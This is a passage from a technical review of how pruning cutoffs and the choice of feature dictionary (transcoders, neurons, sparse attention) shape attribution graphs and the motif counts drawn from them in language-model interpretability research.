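The ranking adds to this effect because it sums over paths. A feature that the walk reaches by three paths, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, has an influence of 0.5. It outranks a feature with a single path of probability 0.3, even though that path is stronger than any of the three. Features with several paths to the output are also the most likely to start a feedforward loop.

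This is not a flaw when the aim is to explain one output, but it is a problem when counting loops in the pruned graph to draw conclusions about the model. The size of the effect is unclear because none of the motif studies discussed so far compares counts before and after pruning. The edge cutoff can also have the opposite effect, lowering the loop count by removing the weak shortcuts that turn chains into loops.

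### A chain or a loop, depending on the cutoff

Take a graph in which "Austin" gets 0.9 of its input from "Texas" and 0.1 directly from "Dallas", while "Texas" gets all its input from "Dallas". If "Austin" is the only output and has a probability of 1, the edge scores are as follows. (The example leaves out the node cutoff, which makes little sense for three nodes.)

| Edge | Score | Cumulative share |
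|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 0.9 | 47% |
| Texas → Austin | 0.9 | 95% |
| Dallas → Austin | 0.1 | 100% |

For the same model and prompt, a 90% cutoff keeps the first two edges, which form a chain, while a 98% cutoff keeps all three, which form a feedforward loop.

At the default of 98%, pruning keeps the shortcut if it supplies more than about 4% of the input to "Austin". If it supplied 5% on one prompt and 3% on another, the first graph would contain a loop and the second would contain a chain. A search for frequent subgraphs would then find the shortcut only in the first, even though the model processes the prompts almost identically.

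The cutoff is a share of the total score, so whether an edge survives also depends on the rest of the graph. Suppose the shortcut still supplies 10%, but the indirect route passes through more features. The default cutoff keeps the shortcut when the indirect route has five edges. With six, the indirect route accounts for 98.2% of the total, so the cutoff removes the shortcut even though its score hasn't changed.

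### How much of a graph survives every cutoff

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, prunes one attribution graph at several settings and records how often each edge survives. The *stability* of an edge is

*s*(*e*) = (number of settings that keep *e*) / (number of settings)

Edges with a stability of 1 form the *consensus circuit*. The first version of the paper uses three pairs of node and edge cutoffs: 60% and 95%, 80% and 98% (the defaults), and 90% and 99%.

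On a representative prompt, 25,478 edges survived at least one of the three pruning settings, but only 625, or 2.5%, survived all three. The mean Jaccard similarity between the edge sets was 0.13. The 625 shared edges carried 47% of the total influence of the 25,478. Another 6,214 edges, each dropped by at least one setting, carried 45%. Parekh suggests reporting these as possible alternative pathways instead of dismissing them as noise.

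These numbers make the graphs look more different than they are. The graphs from the two settings that keep the most edges share 6,917 edges. If the three graphs were fully nested, with 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges, their pairwise Jaccard similarities would be 0.02, 0.09 and 0.27, with a mean of 0.13. This matches the range and mean Parekh reports. Loosening the setting apparently added edges without replacing the existing ones.

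It also means that the consensus is the smallest of the three graphs. Parekh's own check is consistent with this, since leaving out the most generous setting still gives 625 edges, with the same 78% of the full graph's influence. An edge that survives the strictest setting survives the other two almost automatically, so agreement among the three settings is weak evidence that the edge is robust.

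*Circuit Condensation* (2026) compares circuits found with different random seeds, using two measures that are less sensitive to size than Jaccard similarity. The first, *containment*, is the share of the smaller circuit that is also in the larger one. The second is the Jaccard similarity divided by the value expected for random edge sets of the same sizes. On indirect object identification, containment was 0.93 and Jaccard similarity was 0.53, about 205 times the value expected by chance. Three fully nested graphs would have a containment of 1, even if their Jaccard similarity were low.

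Parekh acknowledges the problem in a later version of the paper. With the three nested settings, the consensus was identical to an individual graph on all 50 prompts tested with Gemma-2-2B. Parekh therefore crosses the node and edge cutoffs, so that one setting keeps few nodes but many of their edges (60% and 99%) and another keeps more nodes but a smaller share of their edges (90% and 95%). With nine such settings, the mean Jaccard similarity was 0.33 on Gemma and 0.35 on Llama-3.2-1B. The consensus matched an individual graph on only 8 of the 50 Gemma prompts and on none of the 20 Llama prompts.

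This is a better test, but the size of the consensus still depends on which settings the researcher includes. In the first version, the consensus had 180 edges with a grid of 25 settings, 625 with the original three, and 887 with a different three. The abstract of *CIRCUS* for ICML 2026 reports a consensus that is 28 times smaller than the union of all the graphs and has 86% of the full graph's influence.

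It also isn't clear how much the influence figures mean. In the later version, the consensus edges retained more influence than the same number of random edges from the union on only 37 of the 50 Gemma prompts. That is surprisingly low, since edges that survive every setting should be much stronger than average.

Parekh also used patching, which restores recorded activations in a damaged run of the model to see whether the answer recovers. The first version describes setting random parts of the residual stream to zero, then restoring the stream at the layers and positions of the consensus nodes. On 20 prompts, restoring the consensus locations raised the correct token's logit by an average of 19.4, compared with 6.8 for random locations and 1.6 for locations matched on influence. The consensus locations raised the logit more than the random ones on 18 prompts (*p* = 0.0004 by a sign test)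 and more than the matched ones on 17 (*p* = 0.0026).

The result was much weaker when Parekh replaced half the activations with those from another prompt. This test is arguably more realistic, because zeroed activations never occur in normal use. The average recovery was 7.3 for the consensus, 3.5 for random places and 0.4 for matched ones. But the consensus beat the random places on only 12 of 20 prompts and the matched ones on 13, and neither sign test was significant (*p* = 0.50 and 0.26). A few prompts with large effects seem to account for most of the difference in the averages.

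There are other reasons for caution. In both experiments, the locations matched on influence did worse than random ones, which is odd if influence measures importance. The later version gives the same averages as the first experiment but describes a different procedure, which takes activations from a prompt with a different answer. Restoring a whole residual-stream vector also brings back everything the model had stored there, so even a clear success would be stronger evidence for the locations of the consensus nodes than for the edges between them.

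### Choices other than the cutoff

Parekh varies only the thresholds. The first version lists the feature dictionary as another source of uncertainty but leaves it to future work. An edge that survives every threshold has therefore been tested against only one of the choices that went into the graph.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varies seven choices in finding circuits for one task, indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small: the scoring method, ablation method, replacement inputs, evaluation metric, threshold, prompt wording and random seed. The circuits connect attention heads and MLP layers, not features. Mahale tested 15,840 combinations of these choices, and about half produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether the behaviour is located in early, middle or late layers.

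Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. Fixing the threshold reduced this only to 71%, while fixing the evaluation metric reduced it to 59%. The two most common statements together covered about 70% of the circuits, and one placed the behaviour in the early layers while the other placed it in the late layers. This suggests that varying only the threshold reveals a small part of the disagreement.

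Circuit size matters much more than the threshold setting, because the same threshold can produce circuits of very different sizes. When the statement mentioned only the layers, two combinations disagreed 57% of the time overall, but 27% of the time when their circuits had the same number of edges. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its edges, partly because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. This suggests comparing graphs of equal size in motif searches, as well as graphs pruned at equal percentages.

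Any cutoff turns a continuous score into a yes-or-no decision, so small changes in the scores can change the graph a lot. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) give an example in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the task of naming a later year than the one in the prompt. They changed how they combined scores across prompts and how they replaced activations. The new circuit had 10 edges and the old one 28, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.086, which means they shared three edges. Yet the two circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 20% and 19%.

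Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard similarity is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings of the prompts. They note that their measure treats all edges alike, and that a weighted one might reveal a stable core inside a changing periphery. Parekh did find that edges surviving all 25 settings had about 70 times the average influence of edges surviving only one, but a large gap is unsurprising because the settings select edges by influence.

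Pruning also requires choosing a rule for ranking features. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) compares several rules for selecting cross-layer transcoder features. One, FAP, ranks features by their estimated individual effect on the output. A variant, FAP-Synergy, also favours features just below the cutoff that have little effect alone but matter in combination with features already chosen.

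KL divergence measures how far the pruned model's predictions were from the original's, so lower is better. On indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B, with 50 features per prompt, FAP-Synergy scored 1.22, plain FAP 1.33 and a ranking by activation size 1.59. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation across prompts, which was about 0.6. With 200 features, both versions of FAP scored 0.85 and the activation ranking 1.32. With still more features, the methods based on gradients and patching gave similar results.

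The choice of pruning rule seems to matter most in small graphs, which people prefer to read and can mine most easily. A rule that scores features one at a time may also leave out motifs whose parts work only in combination.

A mechanism can be stable even when the edges found for it vary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with an edge similarity of 0.37 that produced equivalent outputs on every group of inputs tested. When the researchers extracted a circuit three times from the same kind of input, 27–79% of the edges appeared in only one or two of the three extractions. If a motif disappears at another cutoff, its count is fragile, but the model may still use the mechanism.

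### What the cutoff does to motif profiles

Only one check, in the circuit-motifs census, seems to have directly tested how the edge cutoff affects motifs. Pruning one graph at several cutoffs gave motif profiles with cosine similarities between 0.84 and 0.99. Similarities ranged from 0.87 to 0.99 between neighbouring cutoffs and were lowest between cutoffs that were far apart.

The census treated this as a sign that the profile is stable. But the average profiles of different task categories had similarities of 0.90 to 0.998 with each other. Changing the cutoff on a single graph can therefore change its profile at least as much as switching from arithmetic to creative writing changes the average profile. If users saved their graphs with different cutoffs, this could account for some of the reported differences between tasks.

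The comparison is slightly biased against the tool, because an average over several graphs varies less than a single graph. Comparing individual graphs from different tasks, all pruned the same way, would be better. However, the impossible patterns inflate every similarity, so the patterns that can occur may change considerably even when the similarity is 0.84.

### Searching for motifs despite pruning

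The simplest precaution is to run the search at several cutoffs and report the range over which each pattern appears. The cutoffs should cross, as in Parekh's later version, so that the graphs aren't nested, because a nested series mostly tests whether a pattern is in the smallest graph. Fixing the number of nodes and edges in some runs would also help, so that differences in graph size aren't mistaken for differences between tasks.

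Weighted counts reduce the dependence on the cutoff. A researcher could multiply the two routes of each feedforward loop together, so that a loop from *i* to *k* through *j* counts as

*A*<sub>*ki*</sub> · *A*<sub>*kj*</sub>*A*<sub>*ji*</sub>

In the Dallas example, this gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09. Removing the shortcut would lower the total by 0.09, whereas an ordinary count would fall from one loop to none. The total over all loops is Σ<sub>*k,i*</sub> *A*<sub>*ki*</sub>(*A*²)<sub>*ki*</sub>, which takes one matrix multiplication to compute. An ordinary computer can do this in under a minute for a graph of 7,500 features, so the researcher wouldn't have to prune the graph before counting.

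If a search needs a pruned graph, the random graphs it is compared with should be pruned in the same way. The usual method rewires the graph after pruning has removed the dead ends, so extra loops created by pruning look like a property of the model. Instead, the researcher could apply the weight shuffle proposed earlier to the full graph, matching token positions as well as layers, then prune each shuffled graph and count its loops. The loops would suggest a property of the model only if the original graph has more of them after pruning than the shuffled graphs do.

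Pruning even a thousand shuffled graphs is practical, because it needs only each node's influence on the output, which a program can find in one backward pass through the edges without inverting a matrix. The main complication is again size. Shuffling may spread influence over more nodes, and the 80% cutoff would then keep a larger graph. The researcher would have to adjust the cutoffs until the shuffled graphs were about as large as the real one, or compare the number of loops for a given number of edges.

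## How the feature dictionary shapes the patterns that are found

Pruning can only select from the features in the dictionary. Different transcoders trained on the same model will produce different graphs for the same prompt, even with identical pruning, and a motif may appear in one set of graphs but not the other. Comparing motif counts with those in random graphs doesn't solve this, because rewiring moves the edges but keeps the same nodes.

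### Split concepts and broken curves

Sparse training often divides one concept among several narrower features, a problem known as *feature splitting*. Suppose a transcoder has five "Texas" features, all active on the Dallas prompt. The single chain from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin" becomes five chains. If the "Dallas" feature also promotes the "say Austin" feature directly, one feedforward loop becomes five. If "Dallas" and "say Austin" each split into three features as well, and every feature keeps its concept's edges, there are 45 loops.

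Random graphs that preserve layers and token positions would not correct for this. Rewiring would spread the edges over unrelated features at the same positions, so the original graph would seem to have too many loops.

Splitting a feature can also hide a pattern, because different fragments may be active on different prompts. This happened with the twelve "during" prompts, and Ameisen and colleagues found that the features involved seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew. A larger dictionary reproduces the model better but may lower the support of any motif defined by feature indices.

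A related problem is *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. A general feature for US cities can end up covering every US city except New York and Los Angeles. A search that relied on this feature could find a pattern on the Dallas prompt and miss the same pattern on a prompt about New York.

In the August 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues report that transcoders can similarly "shatter" the curve along which a model represents a quantity. Other research suggests that models place numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition show "lookup table" features for particular combinations of inputs. A model could compute two sums by the same trigonometric procedure, and their graphs could still share few features.

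Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examines how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, selected influential ones from the 1711 graph, and measured their effect for other starting years. One affected the prediction only for starting years from 1706 to 1714, and another only for 1711. The researchers suspect that many similar features cover the other years. However, they selected features using a single prompt, which favours those specialised for years near 1711.

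Narrow features aren't always artifacts of the transcoder, though. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared features with the model's own neurons. They examined eight features in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, each of which responds most strongly at a particular distance along a line of text. Seven of them each followed the response curve of a single neuron, so the model itself has narrow neurons in that layer.

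They also studied addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which earlier work had traced to 28 neurons in layer 18 that respond periodically to numbers. Three public transcoders contained features closely matching these neurons, and removing those features' contributions cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. These dictionaries therefore preserve at least part of the periodic structure.

### Chains that become direct edges

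Because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers, it can replace a chain of several features. In two graphs that Ameisen and colleagues made for the same prompt, the average path length from input to output was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders (PLTs).

The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" shows how graphs built with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) differ from those built with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). The PLT graph contains a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, each passing the signal to the next. The CLT graph replaces them all with features in layer 1, which makes the graph easier to read and makes a single missing feature less likely to break the path.

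The feature dictionary also changes the motif counts a lot. Seven features in successive layers, each with an edge to all the later ones, contain 35 feedforward loops, while a single feature in their place contains none. Most of the loops in the PLT graph would therefore come from repeated "Copenhagen" features.

But merging can also remove real steps. In the PLT graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange. If the exchange also occurs in the original model, the CLT graph is wrong about the mechanism, even though it gives the right output.

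The direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" may have a similar explanation. A "Dallas" feature in a CLT could learn to write what a later "Texas" feature would normally contribute. If a "Texas" feature also remained in the graph, the graph would contain a feedforward loop where the model has only a chain. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens on the Dallas prompt.

Shabalin and Piotrowski offer some preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections may not be faithful to the model. In two public CLTs, for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, features that wrote more to later layers resembled the model's neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. But a feature that combines the work of several layers could hardly resemble one neuron in one layer, so we should expect a negative correlation even if the feature is a fair summary of those layers.

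### The same prompts with two kinds of transcoder

The circuit-motifs census tests the feature dictionary's effect directly by comparing the normalised significance profiles of CLT and PLT graphs of Claude Haiku for 21 matched prompts. The average profiles had a cosine similarity of 0.981, but the most over-represented pattern differed between the two graph types.

| | CLT graphs | PLT graphs |
|---|---|---|
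| Mean score for feedforward loops | 0.424 | 0.479 |
| Mean score for chains | 0.441 | 0.384 |
| Graphs in which chains scored higher | 13 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

According to the census, the difference arises because CLTs span several layers, which should favour chains. Repeated features may also explain it. If PLT graphs often contain groups like the seven Copenhagen features, they will have extra loops that a CLT removes. Merging near-identical features in the PLT graphs and counting again would help distinguish between these explanations.

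The similarity of 0.981 is less impressive than it looks, because the two patterns in the table make up only about 37% of the squared length of either profile. Much of the rest must come from patterns with cycles, which cannot occur in attribution graphs. Which pattern scores highest also depends on the cycles in the random graphs, since acyclic random graphs would have given loops and chains opposite scores.

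The prompt-by-prompt results are more troubling. Across the 21 prompts, loop scores from CLT graphs had a correlation of about zero with loop scores from PLT graphs, and the same was true of chain scores.

So the average profile is similar across dictionaries, but the differences between prompts are not. Acyclicity can largely explain the average, whereas a comparison of arithmetic with creative writing depends on the differences between prompts. With only 21 prompts, a true correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 could produce an estimate near zero, so a larger study might find some agreement. For now, differences between tasks measured with one kind of transcoder can't be assumed to hold for another.

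### Steps that the graph leaves out

All the influence traced back from the output ends at either input tokens or error nodes, and the replacement score is the share that ends at tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give two example graphs for one prompt, which scored 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with PLTs that had the same number of features. The remaining 39% and 63% of the influence ends at error nodes, so it lacks a complete explanation.

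Small changes in training also affect this share. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that selecting a fixed total of 360 active features per token across all layers, instead of giving each layer its own quota, raised the replacement score by an average of 0.04 over 100 prompts.

Some prompts have more missing steps than others. Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't find what had triggered the refusal. A motif search might report that ordinary and disguised harmful requests use different circuits when the graphs differ only because the transcoder handles unusual text badly.

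Error nodes also distort unlabelled counts because they have no incoming edges, so they can begin a chain or a loop but never be in the middle of one. A census would have to include counts with and without them.

Because attention is frozen, the graph also omits how the model chooses which earlier words to attend to. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Models usually do this with *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current word and read what came after it. The graph shows edges from "Sally" features to "say Sally" features, but not how the second "Aunt" led the model back to the first.

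The same pattern, in which a word promotes its own repetition, would recur across many prompts whether the model located the word by matching the preceding word, by its grammatical role, or in some other way. A search could therefore group several mechanisms under one motif. Mechanisms that consist mainly of directing attention would not appear as motifs.

A single edge between positions can combine the effects of many attention heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) breaks the edges of CLT graphs down by head. In one GPT-2 example, more than forty heads were needed to account for 80% of the effect, compared with five after further training to make attention sparse. Over ten pruned graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads to reach 90%. Two graphs of an ordinary model can therefore share an edge that runs through largely different heads.

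### Dictionaries trained from different random seeds

The features in a dictionary depend partly on the seed, the number that sets the random weights training starts from, so they are not a fixed property of the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested the effect of changing the seed on sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations instead of imitating its computation. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active per token (TopK) agreed less across seeds than an older type.

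Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the same kind of test on transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as shared if the second dictionary had a feature with similar input and output weights, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for each. They also checked which shared features closely matched a single neuron, and called these *neuron features*.

| Dictionary size | Shared features | Share of dictionary | Share of feature activations | Shared features that match a neuron |
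|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 30% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 25% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 22% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 14% | 48% |

A dictionary about thirty times larger has only a little more than twice as many shared features. The largest dictionary has 22,000 shared features, close to the layer's neuron count of 20,480 (counting positive and negative activity separately).

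Motifs defined by feature index are hard to compare across dictionaries. To look for the same motif with another dictionary, a researcher would first have to match features by their weights, and most features have no match. If 20% of active features had a counterpart and the nodes of a motif were independent, all three features of a three-feature motif would have counterparts less than 1% of the time. Even a motif found in hundreds of graphs made with one dictionary might be impossible to look for with another.

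That calculation is probably too pessimistic for pruned graphs, which keep the most influential features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the stable features of sparse autoencoders carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers in all but one of the transcoders they tested. In early layers, neuron features made up a third of the nodes or less.

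Gerasimov and colleagues also found that groups of unstable features span low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds, although each dictionary divides these subspaces into features differently. A motif between groups of features could therefore be stable even if no individual feature is. This supports forming supernodes before searching for motifs, though the grouping should ideally be repeated for each dictionary.

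The features a transcoder learns can depend heavily on how it is initialized. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one transcoder from random weights and another whose features were initialized to align with neurons. Both reached the same loss, but the second did so faster. After training, 11% of the first transcoder's features and 92% of the second's had input weights resembling a neuron's. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has found the units the model uses.

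### Circuits made of neurons

Using the model's own neurons as nodes avoids these choices. Neurons have no seed to vary once the model is trained, and they reproduce the MLP layers exactly, so the graph needs no error nodes. The usual objection is that a neuron circuit would be too large and its nodes too hard to interpret.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) challenges the first part. It studies subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". Keeping only about 200 MLP neurons active almost fully preserved the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them almost fully removed it. Circuits made from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same faithfulness.

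Arora and colleagues improved on earlier neuron circuits by making two changes. They used the neurons' activations inside the MLP instead of the layer's output, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also scored neurons with a single gradient through a linearised copy of the model, instead of the standard average of gradients over several altered inputs. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders, but had selected neurons by how active they were rather than by how much they affected the output.

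Neither neurons nor transcoders did better in every comparison. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons had lower replacement scores than Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders, but not lower than TopK transcoders. In a different test, they replaced the MLPs with the most active neurons and a small trained correction. The resulting model matched the original model's predictions better than the transcoders did.

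Neuron circuits have many edges despite having few nodes. Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. Counting motifs in such graphs would run into the same density problems as before. A concept spread over several neurons also creates parallel paths, although these at least run through real components of the model.

On the Dallas prompt, their program selected 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers chose 23 of these neurons that had meaningful descriptions, and the 23 fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's answer. Reducing the activity of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar prompts.

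This is good evidence that the steps in the Dallas graph are not just a product of transcoders. It is less decisive because the researchers knew the six groups from the earlier study and set aside more than 90% of the neurons. Their later system, ADAG, recovered the steps with automatic clustering, though still on prompts about capitals.

Neurons also leave the problem of attention untouched, because Arora and colleagues freeze the attention patterns as well.

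### Adding attention to the graph

OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, takes the opposite approach and extends the dictionary. Its *complete replacement models*, announced in *Llamascopium* in February 2026, combine transcoders for the MLP layers with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), a sparse replacement for attention.

Attention heads, like neurons, may combine several functions, and one function may be spread over several heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes Lorsa, which replaces a layer's heads with thousands of simpler ones, only a few of which are active at a time. Each new head writes in a single direction, and some are cleaner versions of known types, including induction heads.

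Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, with Lorsa heads as nodes alongside transcoder features. For each Lorsa head, the site lists the individual features and pairs of features that contributed most to its attention from one position to another. Each pair has one feature at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. On the Aunt Sally prompt, such a graph could in principle show that "Aunt" at the end matched the earlier "Aunt".

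Lin and colleagues show a version of the Dallas graph with attention nodes, but no published study appears to have searched a collection of these graphs for motifs. Such a search would need different counting rules. An edge that ran directly between two positions may now pass through an attention node, which turns a three-node chain into a longer one. The pairs are harder to handle because their two features may direct attention only in combination, and ordinary edges can't represent that joint effect.

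Lorsa is also a learned dictionary, so its heads may split, miss part of the computation or change with the random seed, as transcoder features do. ACC++ avoids these risks by tracing the causes of attention through the model's own heads, but its tracing stops at MLP outputs.

### Why dictionaries are still useful

Labelled motifs need nodes that people can name, and despite these problems, dictionaries often provide better ones than neurons do. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski took the feature and the neuron that best detected it and looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The feature was responding to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the neuron almost never was.

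In another example, Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 were active, and each also responded to unrelated things. The transcoder had features specifically for "red", formed by combining two to four neurons. A search for "colour word, then its translation" would be straightforward with those features but very difficult with the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents such concepts as separate units.

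Researchers can use more than one dictionary. They could graph the same prompts on the same model using two PLTs trained from different seeds, a CLT and the model's neurons, then group the nodes in each graph by role and report every motif's support under all four. The sequence of city, state and capital has already appeared in CLT graphs of Haiku, transcoder graphs of Gemma-2-2B and neuron circuits of Llama. Finding it in all three is more convincing than finding it in one, but the models differ as well as the nodes, so this isn't the controlled comparison that the field needs.

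Agreement between dictionaries is the strongest evidence for a motif when the dictionaries have different weaknesses. Two PLTs trained from different seeds may both split "Texas" into fragments and produce the same extra loops, but neurons would not reproduce an error caused by sparse training. All four dictionaries would still miss how the model directed its attention, so a fifth set of graphs with attention features would be worth adding. A motif that appears under only one dictionary may still be real, because the others may lack a clean feature for one of its steps. A researcher should check whether they do before treating the motif as a mechanism of the model.

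## Testing whether a recurring pattern is a mechanism

A motif that appears at several cutoffs and with several dictionaries is probably not an artifact of either, but it may still play no part in producing the answer. To call it a general mechanism, a researcher needs to show that the same intervention on the motif has the same predicted effect on prompts that were not used to find it.

For the pattern city → region → say the answer, the researcher could find the motif on half of the prompts and then write down a rule for picking out the "region" features on any new prompt, the intervention, and the expected result. For example, on a new prompt about a city in Ohio, suppressing the "Ohio" features and switching on the "Texas" features should make the model answer "Austin". The motif's score is the share of new prompts on which the expected result occurs, compared with the share for a control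 intervention.

The rule has to be fixed before the test. Birardi tuned the swaps between US states separately for each pair, so the results show that the features can change the answer, but not how often anyone could have predicted the change.

The prediction should also cover prompts where the motif should not matter. Suppressing the "region" step should affect questions about capitals and official languages but not addition. If performance drops on all of them, the researcher may have just broken the model.

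### The same wiring can behave differently

An unlabelled feedforward loop gives no such prediction, and biologists disagree about how much they can infer from wiring alone. In *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) simulated the *bi-fan*, in which two regulator genes each control the same two target genes. They used about 30 differential equations to model the process from a regulator binding to DNA through to protein production, and compared five variants, four of them based on cases reported in yeast.

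One variant of the bi-fan passed its two inputs straight through to its outputs. Another acted as an AND gate because both regulators had to bind before the target gene switched on, and a third acted as an OR gate because either regulator was enough. The AND and OR variants have the same arrows with the same signs. Ingram and colleagues concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behaviour.

The best evidence that a recurring pattern can be a mechanism comes from experiments on living bacteria. A mathematical model had predicted that a coherent feedforward loop would delay a cell's response in one direction only. Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003), in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, tested this on the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose. The genes switched on about 20 minutes later than a similar set without the loop, but switched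 off without any extra delay. A loop like this can filter out brief, accidental signals.

Alon's group later found the opposite in the genes for flagella, which bacteria use to swim. These genes switched on without a delay but stayed on for about an hour after the signal stopped. Deleting the middle gene of the loop removed this delay in switching off. So feedforward loops can have a function in living cells. *Network hypermotifs in biological systems*, a 2026 review, treats such functions as established by experiment. But the two cases also support Ingram's argument. The arabinose genes need both regulators, while either one is roughly enough for the flagella genes, so the loop delays switching on in the first case and switching off in the second.

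Macía, Widder and Solé (2009), in *Specialized or flexible feed-forward loop motifs*, note that researchers have repeatedly questioned the idea that each wiring has one behaviour. Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, find a closer link between wiring and function by defining function more abstractly. One of their measures is the variety of repeating cycles that a pattern of on-off switches can settle into. That measure is no use for attribution graphs, because they have no feedback and so can't cycle.

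The delays don't carry over to language models either, because they come from the time proteins take to build up, and nothing comparable happens in the single pass that an attribution graph describes. The difference between AND and OR does, because the features that Ameisen and colleagues use activate only when their total input exceeds a threshold. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 3 directly from "Dallas" and 4 from "Texas". If its threshold is 2, either input is enough, and the feature stays active when the researcher suppresses "Texas". If its threshold is 5, it activates only when both are present. The edges are identical in the two cases, but the thresholds are stored in the transcoder, so a researcher could sort loops into AND and OR types before counting them.

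### Intervening on the original model

Ablating or swapping a motif's nodes in the original model rules out patterns that exist only in the replacement model. Arora and colleagues' ablations, Zhao and colleagues' corrections of arithmetic and Parekh's patching were all such tests, but they used prompts the researchers had already traced.

A single type of intervention can miss a real mechanism. Researchers can damage a component during a normal run (*noising*) or restore it during a damaged run (*denoising*). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* summarises Heimersheim and Nanda's result that, when a circuit works like an AND gate, noising finds all its components but denoising finds only the output. The reverse is true when it works like an OR gate. A researcher who only suppresses "Texas" may therefore see little change if the shortcut from "Dallas" is enough by itself.

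Any large ablation will hurt a model, so the damage needs a comparison. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablate a circuit, then a random set of components from outside it with the same number of each type. They define

necessity = (accuracy after random ablation − accuracy after circuit ablation) / normal accuracy

A positive score means the circuit matters more than an arbitrary set of the same size. Most of the ablations set components to zero, which may put the model in a state it never normally reaches. However, replacing activations with their average over altered prompts gave similar results. The drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for attention heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons.

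Sometimes no fair control exists. For example, Gemma-2-2B's addition circuit contains 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, which leaves only two for a control that needs 24. For a motif made of features, a good control would be other subgraphs with the same shape, layers and token positions, and with similar influence on the output. If the influence isn't matched, the test may only show that the motif contains influential features.

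### Recurring parts and important parts

Li and Subramani also measured how consistent circuits are across prompts and how specific they are to a task. They used five models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. They defined each prompt's circuit as the top 10% of components by attribution score, and the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They then tested the task's circuit on 200 other prompts.

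*Reuse* is the average share of a prompt's own circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The *specificity gap* is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average drop when each of the other five tasks' circuits is ablated. For Gemma-2-2B, the analysis was repeated with sparse autoencoder features.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
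| Reuse, five models (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% | – |
| Specificity gap, five models (points) | 0.7 | 29.4 | – |
| Reuse, Gemma-2-2B | 91–100% | 9.4% | 17.3% |
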